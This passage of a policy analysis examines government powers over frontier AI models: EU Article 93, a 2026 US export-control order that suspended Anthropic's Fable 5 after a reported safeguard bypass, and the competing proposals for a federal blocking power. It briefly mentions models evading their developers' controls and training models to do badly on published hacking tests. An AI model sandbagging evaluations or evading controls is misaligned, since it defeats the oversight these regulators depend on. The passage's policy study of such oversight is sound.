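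The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these providers on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, require measures to reduce a risk, and fine the provider. In serious cases it can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Suppose the AI Office hears that a chatbot sold in Europe will explain how to make a nerve agent if the user phrases the question as a school exercise. The Office could ask the developer for its test results and then run its own tests. It could then open a "structured dialogue" with the company under Article 93. If the company offers to add a filter, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter. If the company refuses, the Commission can request that it take the model off the market.

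The Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply with a request. For a developer with €20 billion in yearly turnover, the maximum fine is €600 million, or 3% of turnover. California's highest fine for a single violation would be about 0.005% of the same turnover.

Article 93 is oddly vague about when the Commission may use its most drastic power, which is to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk, its evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on the more drastic power does not repeat that test and requires only that action be "necessary and appropriate". US bank law, by contrast, reserves its higher test for emergency orders. EU courts would probably narrow the gap, since they require officials to act proportionately, but a developer cannot tell from Article 93 how dangerous its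 model must be before the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it.

Developers do not need the Commission's approval before a release, but they must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk, which may be months before launch. The Commission might be able to act at that stage by using its power to restrict a model's availability, although "withdraw" and "recall" imply that the model is already out. If the developer has published the weights, the Commission can make the developer remove them from its own website, but copies that others have downloaded will remain.

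The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* argues that the three American state laws together form a coherent system comparable to the EU's. This is a good description of the paperwork requirements, since a developer could use much of the same framework, risk assessment and incident procedure in all four places. But none of the states has a counterpart to Article 93 or to the duty to mitigate, the parts of European law that could stop a developer that keeps careful records but has a dangerous model.

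### Enforcement so far

The AI Office has relied mainly on talks with providers. According to a European Commission FAQ, it has held "technical compliance dialogues" since 2025 about how providers assess and reduce systemic risks. The office calls these dialogues its "first tool of choice" and expects them to continue, and perhaps intensify, now that it has formal powers. Wilson Sonsini says the office may use those powers if a dialogue does not resolve its concerns.

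Developers can therefore learn what "mitigate" means before anyone punishes them, which answers much of the complaint about fair notice. But private dialogues have the same drawback as confidential bank examinations, and outside experts cannot object if the office asks for too little. The Commission could fix some of this by publishing the general lessons without naming the companies. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that companies still find many of the law's technical distinctions hard to interpret.

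The office may also have too few people to judge the answers it gets. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI until December 2027 at the earliest, but this gives the office no extra time because, as Lawfare points out, the delay does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

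New York's law will not take effect until January, and the first audits in Illinois are more than a year away. Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, and the state's Attorney General must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. The summaries will be anonymous and combined, so they may show what kinds of danger are becoming common, but developers will not be able to learn from them whether their own frameworks are good enough.

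## The 2026 export control order against Anthropic's models

No American state law on frontier AI lets an official stop a release because the model is dangerous. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department did so through export control law, which exists mainly to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries. After one letter from the department, Anthropic switched off its two newest models for all customers worldwide. The department withdrew the controls 18 days later but never published a test that the models had failed or passed.

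### The voluntary review that came first

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the letter. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer could ask the government whether its model was a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency would decide using a classified process. If it was, the developer could give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order did not define "covered frontier model".

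According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines before they can be sold. The final order, however, states that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a new model.

The disclaimer applies only to the section on frontier models, and a later section leaves every agency's existing legal authority as it was. Commerce already had its export control powers, so using them did not violate the order, even if a developer reading the order on 2 June would have concluded that it could release a model without asking permission.

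### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had filters that blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations to use in defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards.

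Researchers at Amazon then reported a way round those safeguards, and the government learned of it. At 5:21 p.m. in Washington on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He told the company that it needed a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He gave no reason for the restriction, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The restriction applied even to foreign citizens on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

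Accounts differ on how long the company had to comply. Gizmodo reported less than 90 minutes, and the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reported 90. Anthropic's 12 June statement did not mention a deadline, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says only that the order "took effect immediately". The order may have applied at once, with officials allowing a short time to comply, but neither statement confirms this. Anthropic announced on 12 June that it was already removing access, but Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) puts the shutdown a day later.

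On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He wrote that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that Mythos 5 now had appropriate safeguards for certain users, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if officials were relying on the choice of users to prevent misuse. Lutnick did not explain what made a user trustworthy enough or what Fable 5 still lacked.

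Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised to give officials more early access to its most capable models, tell them quickly about serious misuse, provide computing power for government research and help write a voluntary industry standard. It was already doing some of this. Lutnick's public explanation, as Fortune (2026) reported it, was that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, a phrase that gives developers even less guidance than "unreasonable risk".

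### How an "is informed" letter works

Export controls usually work through a published list. The Commerce Department lists the items that need a licence, and companies look up their products. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security can also impose a licence requirement on a single company, without changing the list, by sending it a private "is informed" letter. The requirement applies as soon as the company has been informed. The letter is in effect a new rule for one company, made under a broad standard and without warning. The bureau had earlier used such letters to restrict Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China.

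Lutnick relied mainly on a regulation about foreign military intelligence. It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will end up supporting military intelligence in China, Russia or one of several other countries. The regulation does not specify how large a risk must be to count as unacceptable, or require the bureau to show the company any evidence. The test concerns who might get the item, so a model could pass or fail regardless of its safeguards. Lutnick's second ground was a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

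The company can apply for a licence, but the bureau reviews applications under this regulation with a "presumption of denial". The order is also hard to challenge in court. The US Code exempts most export control decisions from the statutory procedures that other agencies must follow, including public comment on new rules and the usual judicial review. A court can still consider whether an official acted outside the law altogether, but challengers seldom win on that ground. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend restrictions on exports to a Chinese textile company and stressed that such review is narrow.

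Bank supervisors can also act at once, through a temporary order, but Congress gave banks much more protection:

| | Temporary order against a bank | "Is informed" letter under the military intelligence rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the agency must find | The practice is likely to cause insolvency or other listed harm before the hearing process ends | There is an "unacceptable risk" of use by military intelligence in a listed country |
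| What the firm learns | The alleged facts, from a notice of charges | That it needs a licence |
| When it takes effect | At once | At once |
| Who can review it | A federal district court, if the bank applies within ten days | A court, but only on narrow grounds |
| When it ends | When the case against the bank ends, unless a court suspends it earlier | When Commerce decides |

Fair notice law mainly limits punishment, so it would have given Anthropic little help. Lutnick did not punish the company for releasing the models, and he specified what it had to stop, so it could not complain, as LabMD did, that it had no idea how to obey. But he did not explain in the letter how to make Fable 5 acceptable. Unlike a bank whose supervisor orders it to sell long-dated bonds, which knows when it has done enough, Anthropic had to find out by negotiating.

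Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick about the order on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether he had judged other companies' models by the same standard, and what criteria he would use to lift the restriction. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the process of interagency review and public notice that they said the statute on emerging technologies required.

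Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, testified at a hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments help review licence applications, but he said the bureau does not need their formal approval to send a letter. One department can therefore act quickly on its own reading of the evidence.

### Whether using a model is an export

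Export law had never treated it as an export when someone abroad asks a model like Fable 5 a question and receives an answer while the model stays on a server. Under the regulations, "releasing" controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. This would probably cover a foreign engineer at Anthropic who works with the model's weights. Ordinary customers never see the weights, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to say that Anthropic releases the technology to them.

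The bureau's record supports that view. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of software as outside the rules. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies have relied on these opinions widely and that the bureau still had them on its website. In January 2026 the House also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had the power.

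The government has two reasonable replies. First, the regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that some of a model's answers might qualify, such as those that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. Second, a foreign laboratory could collect an enormous number of answers and train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. It would then have obtained some of what the weights contain without seeing them.

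Both arguments could justify controls on certain answers or customers, but neither easily justifies requiring a licence for every answer to every foreigner. The regulation on military intelligence covers only certain countries, but Lutnick's letter applied equally to Canadians and Germans. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about hostile intelligence services, but says a worldwide requirement of this kind has no precedent.

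Export law was also a poor fit for the danger because it restricted access by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, while Britain's AI Security Institute, which was evaluating the models at the time, would still have lost access. Until the second letter, the order also barred foreign researchers at Anthropic who might have helped repair the safeguards. A law about dangerous models would presumably have restricted access according to what users could do with them.

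#### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. The San Jose company makes software for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes its claim that ground lost to competitors during a suspension "cannot be regained after the fact". Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that the models fall under an exception for "informational materials", which protects the free flow of books, films and similar works.

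Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on the case. The government can now argue that there is no order left to cancel. Legion's best answer would be that Commerce could send another letter at any time.

Anthropic did not join the lawsuit. It had the most to lose from the order, but it also needed the department's goodwill to get its models back. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies in this position may get faster and better results by cooperating than by suing. That is probably sound advice for each company, but if all of them follow it, no court will decide whether the department has the power it claimed. The FTC's data security cases similarly left the law unclear for years because nearly every company settled.

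### The argument over the danger

Commerce acted after the models' release but before any publicly known large harm, like the officer who orders a badly loaded truck off the road. The order worked quickly because Anthropic had not published the models' weights and could shut off access itself.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's leading adviser on AI, gave the fullest public defence of the order. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious failure in Fable's safeguards, and that the administration turned to export controls only when Anthropic refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An official also told Axios that the administration had first tried to get the company to pause, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Asked about press reports that Amazon's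 chief executive had contacted the White House, Kessler told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

Anthropic disputed the facts, saying that officials had given it only verbal evidence and that the reported method was narrow and had caused no known harm. After further testing, it said that several weaker models, including competitors' models, could produce the same results. It also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching these conclusions, but the government has not published an evaluation that contradicts them, and anyone with access to the other models could check the comparison.

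If officials asked Anthropic to act before they issued the order, the company had a chance to avoid it, and Sacks's description of the order as a last resort is fair. Anthropic's two statements do not mention such a request.

#### What would count as too dangerous

The company's more important objection was to the standard. It believes that no developer can currently prevent every bypass of its safeguards, so if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, officials could recall every model. This seems right. A workable standard has to account for how serious a bypass is.

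Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It proposes four questions:

- How much can the user now do that other available tools could not already do?
- How many different harmful tasks does the method work for?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn the result into an attack?
- How easily can other people find the method?

A method would score low on this scale if it needed an expert and yielded nothing new, and high if anybody could copy it from a website and use it to attack many kinds of system. If officials and developers had agreed on such a scale before June, Lutnick could have said which score required a shutdown, and Anthropic could have shown that its repair had lowered the score.

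The first question has a weakness, though, because it compares the model with whatever is already available. If each new model were only slightly more dangerous than the last when someone defeats its safeguards, every release would look acceptable next to the previous one, even if the tenth was far more dangerous than the first. Developers would be setting the baseline for their own products. A regulator could avoid this by also setting an upper limit, such as a level of attack ability that no public model may provide, regardless of what competing models provide.

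#### Suspicion about motives

Anthropic was already fighting the administration over another matter. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, publicly celebrated the export order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. This made some observers wonder whether safety was the real reason for the order.

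Courts have disagreed about the earlier dispute. A federal judge in California found the Pentagon's designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). A divided appeals court in Washington later held that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Neither ruling shows why Commerce acted in June.

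The suspicion was impossible to settle because the letter gave no reasons for the order. Anthropic could not easily prove that Lutnick had acted out of hostility, if he had, and the public could not know whether he had good evidence. *Chenery* requires an agency to explain an order well enough for a court to examine it, but that requirement has little force when the usual judicial review does not apply. Even the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which severely criticizes the administration, allows that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

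### Whether speed justified the letter

The best argument for using export controls is that nothing else was fast enough. Writing a new rule takes months, and Congress had not given any agency the power to suspend a dangerous model. Millions of people could use Fable 5, and a serious bypass can spread online within hours, so waiting for a hearing might have taken too long.

Whether this argument works depends on how likely the danger was and how soon officials could learn more. Suppose a shutdown costs customers $20 million a day, and a serious bypass would let attackers do $500 million of damage a day. Officials should then shut the model down if they think there is more than a 4% chance that the bypass is serious.

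| | Chance that the bypass is serious | Expected damage prevented | Cost of the shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 days | 10% | $150 million | $60 million |
| Next 15 days, after tests | 1% | $75 million | $300 million |

In this example, officials were right to act at once and wrong to continue after the third day. The real figures are unknown, and tests could just as well have shown that the danger was greater than it first seemed. That uncertainty is a reason for a short order that officials must renew with evidence, roughly like a temporary order against a bank. An "is informed" letter stays in force until the department withdraws it, so officials never have to show that the emergency is continuing.

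The need for speed also cannot explain why Lutnick gave no reasons. He could have attached a confidential page describing the problem to his letter to Anthropic without delaying the shutdown. This might have shortened the shutdown, because the company would have known what to fix.

Acting suddenly also harms more than one company. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos 5 after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost that access days later. Foreign governments and businesses now have to plan for losing an American model overnight, which may push them towards less capable models or Chinese ones that they can run themselves. Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, thought Europeans should not read the order as a deliberate attack on them. In Christakis (2026), *The Anthropic episode*, he allowed that it might reflect a legitimate security concern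 or a disproportionate response to one. A published procedure would have helped allies tell which of these it was.

HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on users' nationality. If the company starts checking nationality, it could obey a similar letter by cutting off only foreigners. The next order would then disrupt American customers less, which might make it easier for an American official to send.

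### OpenAI delays GPT-5.6

OpenAI changed its release plans without receiving a letter. It had intended to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". OpenAI described it as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

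No official had ordered OpenAI to wait, so it had no order to appeal. But refusing would have been risky after what had just happened to Anthropic. Suppose a delay would cost a developer $50 million and a forced shutdown would cost $500 million. The developer will agree to wait if it thinks refusing would raise the chance of a shutdown by more than ten percentage points. Wu defended this kind of informal pressure for fast-changing industries in *Agency Threats*, but Brito criticised it for escaping legal checks.

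Kessler made the threat fairly explicit in July. Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked whether the government had the authority to make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that any company tempted to ignore the June executive order's voluntary review process now knows that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict its models.

Critics across the political spectrum concluded that the United States now licenses frontier models without a licensing law. Transformer wrote that a developer needs the government's permission to release one. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, asked whether officials could now switch off an American model whenever someone found a flaw in it. These critics exaggerate the law, since a developer can still release a model without asking and the government must then act to stop it. But they describe the incentives well, at least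 for a company with as much to lose as OpenAI.

Even so, a licence would be better for developers than this arrangement in one respect, because a company that meets its conditions knows that it may sell its product. Anthropic let the US government test Fable 5 before the launch and received the order anyway. CEPA, a think tank, accepts that voluntary frameworks may need coercive tools behind them. That seems true, because the least careful developer may be the one that declines to volunteer. But the threat of coercion encourages cooperation only if cooperating makes a company safer from it. The FTC promises not to pursue a company that disclosed all the facts and relied on its advice. Officials could likewise promise to restrict a model they have reviewed only because of new evidence, and to show that evidence to the developer. The Amazon report might well have met that condition.

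### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its voluntary review framework at the start of August, meeting the executive order's deadline. A White House official confirmed this but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House discussed the framework with selected companies. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that it was still secret on 9 September. By then, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right had written to ask for its publication.

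Officials have a good reason to keep part of the review process secret. If they published the exact hacking tests, developers could train their models to do badly on them and so avoid review, and attackers might learn which abilities the government fears most. But that reason applies only to the tests, so officials could safely publish who makes the decision, how long a review may take, what happens if a model fails, and how a developer can object.

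Secrecy also hurts some developers more than others. Stan reports that smaller companies and those that publish their models' weights were mostly absent from the White House's discussions. A large developer that has seen the framework can plan its launch around a 30-day review, while a small one has to guess whether its model is covered and may not find out until it receives a letter from Commerce. The small developer also has less money to survive a shutdown while it negotiates, and if it has already published the weights, it cannot comply by switching the model off.

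## Proposals for a government power to block a frontier model

By December 2026, Congress had not passed a law designed to let officials block a dangerous AI model. In June, the Commerce Department had to rely on export control law instead, and acted without a published test, a hearing or a time limit. Companies, senators and campaigners have proposed more orderly ways to block a model. They disagree about how dangerous the model must be, who should decide, and whether anyone should have this power.

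### What each proposal would do

OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June. Khan (2026) reprints it with a critical commentary in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The blueprint would require the most capable models to be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block the model. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

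Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework eight days later, and two days before it received the Commerce Department's letter. It suggests that an agency could act after any of four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required risk reports and evaluations.
- The outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
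- The developer or the evaluator found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines or stop the developer from releasing further models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases it could restrict a model already in use. The framework also lists ways to restrain the agency. The agency might have to sue and let a court impose the remedy, and it might be barred from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

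In October, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress. Politico obtained the confidential text, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its account. The government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department would then have to take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington. No other agency could suspend a model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). As reported, the bill would presumably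 rule out another letter like the one in June.

Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (who chairs the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) have discussed a broader law. Rozen reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026) that developers would have a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The Commerce Secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps. The government could also block models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that the senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

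Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the group that criticised SB 53 as too weak, wants a regulator to write minimum safety standards and examine whether developers meet them. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would require each developer to state in its safety framework when it must stop developing or releasing a model. Senior officials could also issue an emergency order against an unforeseen danger that the standards do not cover.

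In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejects a general pause but outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and limits on the overall pace of development. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that the law would let the government stop an internal training run as well as a release. A qualified agency could block a model that reached a set level of capability without matching safeguards. Parekh reads this as applying even when no harm is imminent, which would make it much stronger than the bill Anthropic had been circulating six weeks earlier.

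| | What allows a block | How near the harm must be | Who decides | How the test can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nothing | Not applicable | The developer | CAISI develops new evaluation methods |
| Anthropic's framework | Any of four violations | No requirement | An agency, or a court if the agency has to sue | An agency reviews which developers are covered at least once a year |
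| Anthropic's draft bill | Risk of over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | "Imminent" | A federal judge | Congress would probably have to amend the numbers |
| Senate talks | A model judged unsafe | No published test | The government, then a court if the company objects | No published method |
| ARI's blueprint | A stopping condition in the developer's framework, or an emergency | "Present or imminent" for emergency orders | A regulator, with quick court review of emergency orders | The regulator raises its standards on a fixed cycle |
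| Amodei's outline | High capability without matching safeguards | No requirement, on Parekh's reading | A qualified agency | Probably the agency |

ARI's standards could become stricter but could never allow a lower margin of safety. This would stop companies from lobbying to weaken them, but it could make an overcautious early standard hard to correct. The system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

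### How far the proposals have got

None of these proposals has become law. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill within about a week. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). As of early December, there were still no reports that the senators had introduced a bill or that anyone in Congress had introduced Anthropic's draft.

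Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. The most senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has published her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Any bill will still need the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Amodei's latest proposals have met with a "chilly reception" outside his company, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026).

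State law is another obstacle to agreement. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, and Anthropic's bill would override some of them. But Amodei now says a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and ARI takes a similar view. Two senators who agree on a blocking power might still vote against each other's bills if one wants a single national rule and the other wants to protect SB 53.

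### One model under every test

Suppose evaluators estimate that a new model has a 1 in 200 chance, over the next year, of helping someone carry out a cyberattack that does $40 billion of damage. The expected loss is

1/200 × $40 billion = $200 million

Whether Anthropic's draft bill would let a judge block this model depends first on what "risk" means. If a "risk of more than $1 billion in damage" means that damage of that size is possible, the model's possible damage is 40 times the limit. If it means the probability of the damage multiplied by its size, the model's expected damage is only a fifth of the limit, and a judge could block it only if the chance of the attack were above 1 in 40.

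If the standard depends only on the size of the possible damage, a one-in-a-billion chance of a $40 billion attack is enough, and officials could block almost any capable model. If it depends only on the expected loss, they could not block a model with a 1 in 50 chance of causing the same damage. The word "foreseeable" might exclude very remote dangers, but developers would not know how remote a danger must be to be excluded. Congress could solve most of this by setting minimums in the law for both damage and probability, such as $1 billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance per year. Officials could then block the model with the 1 in 50 chance.

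The word "imminent" is equally problematic, because the chance of an attack in any one month is about 1 in 2,400 if the danger is spread evenly over the year.

| What "imminent" means | "Risk" means possible size | "Risk" means probability times size |
|---|---|---|
| The harm will probably happen soon | No block | No block |
| The harm could happen at any time after release | Block | No block |
| This is the last chance to prevent the harm | Block if the developer is about to publish the weights; perhaps not if it can switch the model off later | No block |

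Courts have sometimes read "imminent" broadly. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case about contaminated land, the U.S. Supreme Court said that a danger is imminent only if the threat is present now, though its effects may not be felt until later. A judge could block the model under that reading but probably not under the word's everyday meaning, and the developer would not know in advance which one the judge would use.

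The other proposals would treat the same model differently. Under Anthropic's framework, the agency could act if the evaluator called a 1 in 200 chance "significant". If an evaluator with enough time and access called it low, officials who disagreed might be unable to act. Under Amodei's outline, the agency would look at whether the model could carry out such an attack and whether its safeguards matched that ability. The agency would not have to estimate how many criminals will try, but somebody would still have to decide which safeguards are good enough. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer could release the model whatever CAISI found.

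Whether a developer has met its duty of care depends on the precautions it could have taken. If a $20 million filter would halve the chance of the attack and so prevent $100 million of expected damage, a developer that left it out would probably be in breach. But a developer that had already taken every precaution worth its cost might have met its duty even if a 1 in 200 chance of disaster remained. The government would have to rely on its separate power to block an unsafe model, and the senators have not published a definition of "unsafe".

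### Blocking a safe model or releasing a dangerous one

A regulator can err by delaying a model that would have done no harm or by letting through one that causes a disaster. To compare these mistakes, suppose there are 200 models like the one in the example. One has a flaw that will lead to a $40 billion attack within a year, and the other 199 are safe. Nobody knows which one is flawed, but a 60-day delay would give its developer enough time to find and fix the flaw.

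If each delay costs society $100 million, delaying all 200 models costs $20 billion and prevents $40 billion of damage. The delays are worthwhile, even though 199 of the 200 will look like mistakes afterwards. At $500 million each, the delays cost $100 billion, and accepting the disaster would be cheaper. The break-even cost is $200 million per delay, which is the expected loss from each model.

A test can greatly reduce the cost of both mistakes. Suppose it catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 5% of safe ones. On average, about 11 of the 200 models would fail. The table leaves out the cost of the test.

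| Policy | Expected damage from attacks | Total cost if a delay costs $100 million | Total cost if a delay costs $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release every model | $40 billion | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| Delay every model | $0 | $20 billion | $100 billion |
| Delay only the models that fail the test | $4 billion | $5.1 billion | $9.4 billion |

If the developer fixes nothing during a 60-day block, the block only postpones the danger. Over the first year, it prevents about 60 days' worth of expected damage, or $33 million per model. An agency that blocks a model should therefore tell the developer what it must change, which Commerce did not do in its June letter.

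Nobody knows how much is lost when a model is delayed. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a company's competitors gain much of what it loses, so society may lose less than the company does. Society could also lose more if the delayed model would have helped hospitals find treatments or programmers fix security flaws.

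The same comparison applies to Amodei's speed limit. He wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh notes that Anthropic's own experimental wait is only 14 days. A company that waited much longer than its rivals would bear most of the burden alone, which is a good reason to put the wait into law.

### What the government would have to prove

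In the example, only about 1 in 12 of the models that failed the test was dangerous. If the government had to prove that a model would probably cause a disaster, it would lose every case, including cases where blocking was clearly worthwhile. It would have a much better chance if it had to prove only that the model posed a serious risk, and would win easily if it had to prove only that the model had failed an agreed test.

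The reports on Anthropic's draft bill do not say how strong the government's evidence would have to be. Neely (2026) argues in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* that the burden of proof, the meaning of "imminent" and who may apply for a block will matter more than the headline numbers.

ARI would let a court uphold an emergency order on "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm. In American administrative law, that phrase usually means evidence that a reasonable person could accept, which is a lower standard than proof that something is more likely than not. ARI also wants development or deployment to stop while the regulator and the developer dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, so uncertainty would count against the developer.

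The Senate proposal might also shift some of the burden to developers. If the Commerce Secretary can demand proof of reasonable precautions, the developer has to assemble the evidence, much as an oil company does in a British safety case. But the senators would have to say whether the government could block a model solely because the proof was unconvincing.

#### What happens while the court decides

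Under ARI's proposal, an emergency order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force during a fast-tracked case, but would lapse if the court had not ruled within a fixed period. Anthropic's framework mentions a similar option for imminent risks. Under such a law, officials could have stopped Fable 5 on a Friday evening, but to keep the order in force they would have had to take their evidence to court by Monday.

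Anthropic's draft bill looks slower. Evaluators would have up to 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report a danger, and Commerce would then have to prepare a case. Federal judges can normally issue a temporary restraining order within hours in an emergency, and perhaps they could here. But the reports describe evaluations as periodic and do not mention a requirement for one before every release. Without that requirement, a company could release a dangerous model between evaluations, and if it had published the weights, the judge's order would come too late.

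OpenAI's proposal has the opposite default, allowing the developer to release the model if CAISI misses its evaluation deadline. Khan points out that the evaluation would restrain developers least when CAISI was busiest. She suggests a limited extension instead, so that the developer still wouldn't have to wait indefinitely.

### Objections to a blocking power

#### A high number may come too late

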